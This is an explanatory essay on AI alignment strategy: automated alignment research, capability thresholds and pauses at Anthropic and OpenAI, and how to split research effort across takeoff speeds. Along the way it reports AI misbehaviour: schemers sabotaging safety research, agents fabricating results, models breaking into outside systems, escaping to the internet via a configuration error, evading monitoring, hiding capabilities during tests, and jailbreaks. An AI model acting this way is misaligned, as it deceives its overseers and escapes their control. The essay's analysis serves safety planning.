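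These are only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to the short deadline. But another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made many of the same mistakes when working on the second question with different software, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

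Experiments could help to answer both questions, so neither was the hardest kind of alignment problem. If AI agents lose direction on these, they are unlikely to do better on questions that no experiment can settle. The trials do not rule out that agents could help a human researcher who chooses the direction and notices when an approach has failed.

Other work supports this division of labour. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three agents in 13 areas of computer science and found that their main problem was weak experiments, though they also fabricated some results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports a study in which only ten of 37 papers by autonomous systems passed an automated review, and human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims even in accepted work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) found that people were still pivotal in directing agents,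 especially in coming up with ideas. That study was about designing tests for AI, which automated alignment researchers need people to supply.

### Honest mistakes that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that a research agent can mislead people without being hostile. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a model's behaviour once the model has real power.

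Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but AI mistakes may be harder to find. Training on human approval favours errors that people overlook, as Wentworth also argues, and AI systems can make mistakes that would not occur to a person. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model being examined that it is in a test, and a human reviewer might not think to check for that.

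Even when every individual study is sound, developers can become overconfident if they overlook an assumption the studies share. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that their next model is secretly working against them. AI researchers then produce ten studies, all of which a safe model would pass, while a hostile model would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is hostile falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, in which case a hostile model would pass every one. The chance that the model is hostile is then about 9%, and another thousand studies based on the same assumption would barely reduce it.

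Copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions, so 100,000 labour-years from a single model could be worth much less than the same amount of work from thousands of different people. Bowkis and colleagues think that debate and similar methods do not solve this problem, because they offer no good way to combine evidence whose errors are related.

Science usually corrects such mistakes over time. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, but abandoned the idea after new experiments and a better theory. In alignment, however, a company might act on an overconfident safety assessment and release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

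Carlsmith observes that some of these problems should also slow capability research, since AI systems cheat on programming tasks and tell researchers what they want to hear. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers can notice a flawed idea for improving capabilities when the resulting model disappoints, but they may mistake a flawed safety argument for a success.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to measure the danger. Developers could test agents on research projects that people completed after the agents' training data ended, so that the answers are known but the agents have not seen them. They could also have one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and see how many of the errors another team finds. Such tests would at least show developers which kinds of error their reviewers miss.

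### Sabotage by the AI researcher

A misaligned AI could also do bad research on purpose. It might plant a flaw in a safety test, or withhold its best ideas so that its developers never learn to detect systems like it. Researchers call an AI that covertly pursues its own aims a schemer.

Carlsmith offers three replies. The first systems good enough to do alignment research may not scheme, particularly if they arrive soon and resemble models that he thought, in 2025, were probably not scheming. If systems would scheme by default, developers might detect or prevent it, and weaker AI could help them learn how. As a last resort, developers could use a suspected schemer for work they can check very thoroughly, while restricting everything else it can do. He calls this frightening and would do it only long enough to find a way to rule out scheming.

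This last resort suits experiments better than conceptual research, because people can repeat an experiment but may have no independent way to test an argument. Even for experiments, AI reviewers are not yet dependable, since current agents could not locate cheating in research well enough on HackBench, a test from *Aligning Autoresearch*.

A more pessimistic view is that any AI capable of serious science will scheme, because it must be able to reflect on itself and make long-term plans, and once it considers what it wants, it will find that its aims differ from those of humans. Carlsmith replies that alignment research as a whole may have a long-term goal without each AI that contributes to it having one. A system can analyse an experiment without planning for the next decade. That is plausible for narrow tasks, but the trials by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that open-ended research depends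 heavily on planning and on knowing when to change course, so the systems best suited to the hardest problems may also be the hardest to trust.

Some critics also think that aligning a superintelligence requires deeper understanding than experiments can provide. Carlsmith agrees that people or their AI systems would need to understand much more than they do now, but he doubts that most of this is beyond the reach of experiment. For example, physicists could test the predictions of Einstein's theory of relativity even though it was a great conceptual advance. He still expects that some important questions about superintelligence can't be tested in advance, so he wants AI to improve people's methods of judgement before they rely on AI for those questions.

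That order of work requires an interval between the first AI that can run good experiments and the first AI whose research people can no longer check. The interval might last for years in a gradual takeoff without anyone arranging it, but it might last only a few weeks in a fast one, and developers would then have to lengthen it by holding back their most capable systems.

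## Capability thresholds and pauses

A threshold rule sets in advance when a developer will pause work on its most capable systems and when it will resume. Development continues until a test shows that a model has, or may have, a specified dangerous capability, then pauses until the developer has put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

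Suppose capability would pass four thresholds in a year, one every three months, and the safeguards for each take five months to build. Without pauses, developers reach the fourth threshold after 12 months. If they pause for five months at each of the first three to build safeguards, they reach it after 27. If capability grows ten times as fast, they reach the fourth threshold in about five weeks without pauses, but with them they still need about 16 months, 15 of which are spent waiting. The pace then depends mainly on how quickly people can build safeguards.

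To shorten the waits, Shah and colleagues would use forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold to decide when to start preparing safeguards. If thresholds are three months apart, starting work on each set of safeguards three months early cuts the total from 27 months to 18.

Unlike the solve-first approach, a threshold rule requires only safeguards that are good enough for the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) says it deliberately left its later safety levels largely undefined until it knew more about stronger models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's policy, had also hoped that conditional pauses would win wider support than an immediate halt, since people who disagree about the risk can still agree on what to do if a test reveals it. But a threshold rule no longer differs from the solve-first approach if, at some threshold, only a full solution to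 alignment would be an adequate safeguard. A developer who followed the rule would then have to wait for that solution while already having a very capable model.

### One threshold from test to decision

OpenAI applied such a rule to its GPT-6 Astra model in August 2026. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

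Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

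OpenAI gave itself a safety margin by acting before it had all of this evidence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical capability, and it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. More than three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold.

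The safeguards had to cover both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI isolated Astra's working environments, monitored its use of tools and trained it to refuse harmful requests. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

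On 1 September OpenAI decided that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release Astra, but it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

At this refusal rate, the other safeguards still have to stop many attacks. An attacker who tried ten unrelated jailbreaks, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI relies on automatic classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts to catch such attackers. A more basic weakness is that OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged whether its own safeguards were sufficient.

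### Safety margins and the timing of tests

A threshold helps only if developers learn that a model is close to it before the model gets there. Their safety margin has to cover the growth between one test and the next, plus the growth while they install safeguards. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the margin m must satisfy

m ≥ g^(T + d)

where T is the time between tests and d is the time needed to install safeguards, both in years. The table assumes that safeguards take two months. It uses the slower and faster growth rates from Davidson's forecast, and gives each margin as a multiple of the current model's effective compute.

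| Time between tests | Margin needed at fivefold growth a year | Margin needed at hundredfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.9 | 22 |
| One month | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Constant testing | 1.3 | 2.2 |

More frequent tests can therefore replace much of the margin, but not all of it, because capability keeps growing while developers install the safeguards.

Developers can also schedule tests by compute, so that testing becomes more frequent when growth speeds up. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's first framework required tests at least once per doubling of effective compute. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set the interval at a fourfold increase, or six months of improvements made after the main training. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* favours the shorter interval. It notes that one important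 ability, learning from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, and says that a threefold increase or less could conceivably change a model's risks.

Scheduling tests by compute still leaves less calendar time for safeguards when growth is fast. Suppose a developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and requires a sixfold margin, the figure in Anthropic's first policy. If a model barely passes one test, then at the next test it will take only 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. The developer then has about three months to install safeguards if effective compute grows fivefold a year, but only about one month if it grows a hundredfold.

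Anthropic (2026) reports that it could not predict capabilities confidently enough to establish that a model was a factor of six below a threshold, so it dropped the sixfold margin in 2024. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Both changes were reasonable while capabilities rose fairly smoothly, but developers would need wider margins and more frequent tests in a fast takeoff.

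Some tests of a model's risks are already too slow, because stronger models are available by the time they finish. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing these tests did not show that the risk was high, so Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous.

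Any testing schedule can fail if a model's capabilities jump past a threshold between two tests. A safety margin doesn't help much either if the model can recognise a test and hide what it can do.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026), which took effect in February, replaced this commitment with a list of what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do and a list of what it recommends for the whole industry.

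Anthropic's main reason is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic also says that one company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cites a report in which RAND calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Williams and Freund point out that the old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

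The new policy still promises delays in two situations involving models that could dramatically accelerate research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but does not commit it to pausing.

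Version 3.4 also revises the threshold for automated AI research, the one that matters most for a fast takeoff. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. In Anthropic's example, effective compute that normally grows ninefold in a year would grow 81-fold. With monthly tests and two months to prepare safeguards, the margin needed would rise from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 3 in effective compute. A developer that widened its margins only after seeing the faster growth could be too late.

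Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They are less concerned because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and because the old policy let it relax its safeguards if competitors did not adopt equivalent ones. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi likewise thinks Anthropic has basically given up hard barriers to releasing models, but would rather it broke its commitments openly than silently.

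Others feel misled. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post about the change, recalls more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. The commenter argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky had already conceded in the post that people could easily think the policy was binding, though he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise it.

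### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work that summer, though it had not made a promise that could not be revised. In July, AI agents in one of its evaluations broke into another company's systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that the slowdown on Astra could be the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

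During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research environments and extended its monitoring. If a monitor now detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule applies a threshold to a single run and works much faster than a company-wide decision. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

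Before restarting its largest run, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. This is close to requiring a safety case, which Shah and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it, as well as to deploy. Requiring a safety case for training would give developers a reason to stop before they finish a dangerous model.

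Despite the new safeguards, a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

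Later in October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents exclude hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. At the start of September OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was much better at staying within scope. Developers therefore cannot assume that a good result for one model will hold for the next, even if the update looks small.

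These cases are evidence that a leading developer will interrupt valuable work after a warning sign. Test results were part of why OpenAI restricted work on Astra, but both training pauses followed actual failures. The training pauses lasted two weeks or less, and the hold on the largest run lasted only weeks, so a two-month correction loop would have been too long for either pause. No binding rule set the length of the pauses, and the company itself decided when it was safe to resume. OpenAI (2026) says its framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

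### Competition and the length of pauses

A rival gains more during a pause when capabilities are growing faster. In two weeks, a rival's effective compute increases by about 6% if it is growing fivefold a year and 19% if it is growing a hundredfold a year. In two months, it increases by 31% at the slower rate and 115% at the faster one. Developers therefore have the strongest competitive reason to cut a pause short when growth is fast, which is also when their safeguards are most likely to be behind.

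Developers could reduce this pressure by slowing down together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier": outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match it. Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to ignore a threshold, but they would not stop a rival from advancing while that company paused. That would require Amodei's other two steps, which no company can achieve alone.

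Williams and Freund think a pause by even one company could change what others do, because it would be a credible sign that the company takes the danger seriously. They also argue that if competition is the obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Karnofsky told his critics on LessWrong that political will to slow AI down had fallen well short of his hopes. One critic argued that AI companies help create that will and should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Another did not think a short pause in recent years would have been useful on its own, but would have supported one because it would have made later pauses much more likely.

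## Dividing research effort between slow and fast scenarios

Researchers cannot count on a pause in AI development long enough to finish their methods. They have to choose projects now, without knowing how fast capabilities will grow, and a project that suits a ten-year takeoff may be a poor choice for a ten-week one.

A field that is uncertain how fast capabilities will grow can develop one method that works at either speed, such as an automatic audit that developers can run on any new model within a day. It can also build a portfolio, in which some researchers prepare for fast growth and others for slow growth, knowing that some of the work will turn out to be useless. A single method avoids that waste but usually requires compromises. For example, an audit quick enough for a fast takeoff can't include the month-long trials that a slow takeoff would allow. A portfolio lets each group do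 the work best suited to one scenario. It also lets a researcher spend a career preparing for a fast takeoff they consider unlikely, as long as others prepare for a slow one.

### Where extra work counts most

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued in 2014 that technical safety work should mostly assume a fast takeoff, even if a slow one is preferable. In a slow takeoff, people would see the danger approaching, and public support for safety work might match or exceed that for work on climate change. The total amount of safety work could then be hundreds of times larger. Researchers who joined later would also know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. In a fast takeoff, these researchers would not arrive in time, so each early researcher would contribute a much larger share of the total.

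The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) applied the same reasoning to problems with uncertain deadlines. If the deadline is early, everyone has less time to work on the problem, so less work gets done and, if returns diminish, each extra piece of work is worth more. Researchers should therefore give early scenarios more attention than their likelihood and importance alone would justify.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise against assuming a fast takeoff, however, when a decision could change the speed of takeoff, such as which kinds of AI to encourage. For example, a new AI design might raise the chance of a good outcome after a fast takeoff from 30% to 35%, and leave the chance after a slow takeoff at 60%. Anyone who assumes a fast takeoff would favour the design. But if it also raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 10% to 20%, the overall chance of a good outcome falls from 57% to 55%.

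Cotton-Barratt and Ord's own example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. Some safety researchers opposed it because it would be hard to understand. Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out that it might also be worse at redesigning itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely, so perhaps safety researchers should prefer it. Byrnes would expect the opposite, since he thinks a brain-like algorithm could cause a jump in capability. People who agree that a slow takeoff is better may therefore disagree about which choices would bring one about.

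### An example with logarithmic returns

How far technical work should favour the fast case depends on how likely that case is and how much work other people will do on each case. Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefit of work on a problem of unknown difficulty often grows with the logarithm of the total effort. If a solution is as likely to take between 10 and 20 years of labour as between 100 and 200, each doubling of effort adds the same chance of finding it.

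Let p be the probability of a scenario and R the total effort that people will put into alignment if it occurs. The expected benefit is then proportional to p · log R, and a small amount of extra work adds p/R per unit. Suppose fast growth has a 10% chance and would leave time for one unit of effort, while slow growth has a 90% chance and would bring 100 units. The value of an extra unit is:

- in the fast case, 0.10 / 1 = 0.100
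- in the slow case, 0.90 / 100 = 0.009

Extra work for the fast case is worth about eleven times as much, although that case is nine times less likely.

A method that works at both speeds may have only a share k of a specialised method's effectiveness in each case. An extra unit of work on it is then worth k × (0.100 + 0.009). This exceeds 0.100, making the general method the better choice, only if k is more than about 92%. If each unit of work for the fast case achieves only a fifth as much, the threshold falls to about 69%.

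| Assumptions | Extra unit for the fast case | Extra unit for the slow case | Effectiveness that a method for both needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.100 | 0.009 | 92% |
| Work for the fast case is a fifth as tractable | 0.020 | 0.009 | 69% |
| Slow growth brings 10 units of effort, not 100 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 53% |
| Each speed has a 50% chance | 0.500 | 0.005 | 99% |
| AI labour raises effort in the fast case to 20 units | 0.005 | 0.009 | 64% |

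The last column compares the general method with the better of the two specialised methods. In the bottom row, that is the method for slow growth.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord assumed that a short takeoff leaves time for little work. That assumption was natural in 2014, when people did all the research. If AI systems could do a great deal of alignment research in a few months, the amount of work done during a fast takeoff would depend more on the supply of AI labour than on calendar time. The case for favouring fast scenarios would then be weaker. Early human work might still be especially valuable in fast scenarios, since people would have to supply the tests and judge the results.

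The value of extra work on each scenario also changes as researchers shift their effort. In the original example, extra work on the fast case stops being more valuable than extra work on the slow case once about 11 units go into it. So even if the first few recruits to a growing field should work on fast scenarios, the field should not put all its effort there.

Returns may not be logarithmic. The Global Priorities Project considers a task with a predictable part that needs 1,000 units of work, so no smaller effort can complete it. If an alignment method needs at least ten units and a fast takeoff allows only two, an extra unit achieves nothing in the fast case. Returns can also be linear. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to clear a heap of rubbish, where each payment removes about the same amount however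 much is already gone. If alignment were like that, work for the slow case would be worth nine times as much as work for the fast case, because the slow case is nine times as likely, regardless of how much others did. Returns are probably closer to logarithmic for finding a new training method and closer to linear for writing thousands of test questions.

### What industry will do anyway

Buck Shlegeris argued in 2022 that takeoff speed should affect which problems early alignment researchers choose. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it already is, so people who worry about it now will have to do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, many alignment faults will appear in ordinary products first, and companies will put many people to work on them. Early researchers should then try to predict which problems companies will neglect, because some may get very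 little effort even if the total is large.

Shlegeris came to think that simple versions of debate and iterated amplification would probably appear without any effort from alignment researchers, because a company that already uses AI to answer questions will obviously use it to help check the next system. He thought the early papers were useful mainly for their analysis of how far such methods could go.

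Company research since then partly fits this prediction. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists separate Google DeepMind teams for subjects including amplified oversight, interpretability and automated alignment research. But the company's safety plan aims to prevent severe harm, so these teams are not simply a commercial response to faulty products.

Wentworth replied that slow takeoff would not make the danger much more obvious, because companies have a commercial reason to keep training a system until its faults stop showing. For example, Facebook changed its news feed when users disliked a version optimized for clicks. Echo chambers were harder to notice because each person's own feed looked fine, but people could still see that other people's feeds were bad. Users don't press the company to fix harms that they don't notice or don't connect with the feed. Wentworth expected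 that fixing the visible faults would, if anything, produce more of the subtle ones.

Others in the discussion thought people would notice misaligned products while using them, and that small AI disasters would make the larger risk clearer. Both sides could be right about different faults. In the worked example, suppose only two of the 100 units of work in the slow case go to faults that users cannot see. If these faults count as a separate problem with the same returns, an extra unit of work on them is worth 0.90 / 2 = 0.45 in the slow case, far more than the 0.009 for slow-case work in general. On Wentworth's view, the hardest problems stay neglected at either speed, so researchers who work on them don't need to know which speed to expect.

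Some research also cannot wait for industry. If a project takes eleven years and extra staff cannot shorten it, starting at the beginning of a ten-year takeoff is too late. Good ideas can take decades to spread, as plate tectonics did among geologists, and a safety method might need acceptance from every developer able to train a dangerous system.

### Early arrival and the value of success

A related debate concerns when powerful AI will arrive, rather than how long takeoff lasts. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It expects later automation to tend to go with slower takeoff. One reason is that AI can improve software faster than it can improve chip designs or expand chip production, and the faster feedback loops are likely to be automated earlier.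 But full automation in 2045 could still lead to a takeoff of a few weeks.

Forethought defines leverage as the impact that a strategy would have if a given scenario occurred. For work on preventing AI takeover, meaning AI systems seizing control from people, it calculates:

leverage = reduction in the probability of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice on technical work mainly concerns the first factor. The second factor, the value of the future, depends on other dangers, such as war, a small group seizing power, or a hasty choice of values that nobody can later revise. Two researchers estimated this value separately. One put it 29% higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, and the other put it 54% higher. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it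 by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition, so they should concentrate on early arrival. It advises funders to plan for dates closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a hurry. A slower takeoff might also give funders a long period to pay for large numbers of AI researchers. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates it would be about two to six times as large after eight years.

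Forethought calls the analysis a rough research note and says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the highest value on the earliest scenario. In the worked example, raising the value of success after slow growth by 50% would lower the threshold for a method that works at both speeds only from 92% to 88%. Differences in total effort can matter much more.

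Forethought also mentions that direct work aimed at the early arrival of advanced AI has the advantage of building a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if there is more time than they expected. However, some long-term work is useful only if it starts early.

### Anthropic's portfolio

A company can also divide its effort according to how hard alignment might be. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out a "portfolio approach" to three kinds of scenario:

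| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic planned to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods, such as training on human feedback, are already largely enough. | Make AI more useful and help policymakers with risks such as unemployment and misuse. |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. | Find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them. |
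| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people. | Collect evidence of this and persuade the world to stop building such systems. |

Anthropic focused mainly on the intermediate scenarios, where it thought research was most likely to change the outcome. It also wanted better ways to measure safety, which would be useful in all three kinds of scenario. In an optimistic scenario, these measurements would show that a system was safe, and in a pessimistic one they would help convince others that it was not. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems existed.

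Takeoff speed does not determine how hard alignment is. Alignment could be easy in a fast takeoff or impossible in a slow one. But an easier problem needs less time. If existing methods were enough, developers could apply them even in a takeoff of a few months, but they might run out of time to finish the scientific work if the problem were of intermediate difficulty.

Anthropic's current Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, is instead organised around goals for security, safeguards against misuse, and policy, most of them with dates. The company retired its existing alignment goal while it reconsiders which goals would be most effective, but it plans to keep updating its published description of how its models should behave. Its plans now address speed explicitly. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of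 top research teams as soon as early 2027. By 15 January 2027, it has promised to publish either a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one.

The roadmap also records that in May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of an ambitious project on extreme security by four and a half months so that staff could work on many smaller improvements. Anthropic expected these improvements to add more safety in the near term, and it doubted that fully isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might exist. Staff still completed a prototype of the extreme security measures by October but did little on physical security.

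Anthropic's Evan Hubinger argues for working on several alignment problems at once. His essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal document in late 2025, lists nine research directions, including interpretability, scalable oversight and automated alignment research. He thinks most current models are fairly well aligned, but that developers have not yet faced the hard parts of the problem, such as training systems to pursue long-term goals in the real world. He supports handing much of the later research to AI. But people may still have to do a large share of it when the hard problems appear, and they can't judge how well an automated researcher is doing on problems they have never studied. A race might also leave too little time to do all the research at the end.

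Some of Hubinger's research directions support one another. He suggests deliberately building models with known faults that resemble the hard problems as closely as possible, so that researchers can practise on them before such problems occur naturally. Researchers could also use these models to test interpretability tools, which are meant to detect misaligned reasoning inside a network. He expects systems to become harder to judge by their behaviour as they grow more capable, but sees no similar reason why their internal reasoning must become harder to inspect. Combining behavioural tests with interpretability is therefore a better hedge than combining two behavioural tests.

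### What diversification costs

Spreading effort too thinly can make every project fail. Thirty researchers could form three teams of ten or ten teams of three. If a project needs at least five people to build its tools and run its experiments, the teams of three may produce nothing that works. Smaller teams look attractive under logarithmic returns, because the first few people on a problem achieve the most, but that reasoning assumes no minimum team size. Projects also compete for computing power, and an experiment on a large model may be impossible with a tenth of the budget.

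A portfolio protects against failure only if its parts fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes to assess how much the techniques' failures overlap.

Many methods for handling fast capability growth depend on that growth being roughly continuous, so a large enough jump could make them all fail at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a jump that would do this, and that each method otherwise has an independent 50% chance of being enough by itself. Three methods then give a 70% chance of success and ten give just under 80%. Adding more methods of this kind could not raise the chance above 80%.

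The next method added to the portfolio could be another that depends on continuity, or a worst-case method that has only a 5% chance of working but is unaffected by jumps. If three continuity-dependent methods are already in place, a fourth raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, and the worst-case method raises it by 1.5. If ten are in place, an eleventh adds about 0.04 points, while the worst-case method adds 1. A small field may therefore do best with methods that share an assumption, but as it grows it has more reason to support methods that are unlikely to work but don't depend on that assumption.

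Work that helps in one scenario can do harm in another. In 2023 Anthropic argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so it had to build such models to study them. It acknowledged that this could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but feared that too much caution would leave safety researchers working on outdated systems. In May 2026 Anthropic repeated that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. If alignment is moderately difficult, what researchers learn from these models may be worth the risk. If it is close to impossible, building them brings the danger nearer. In a fast takeoff, developers would have less time to find out how difficult alignment is before the next model is ready.
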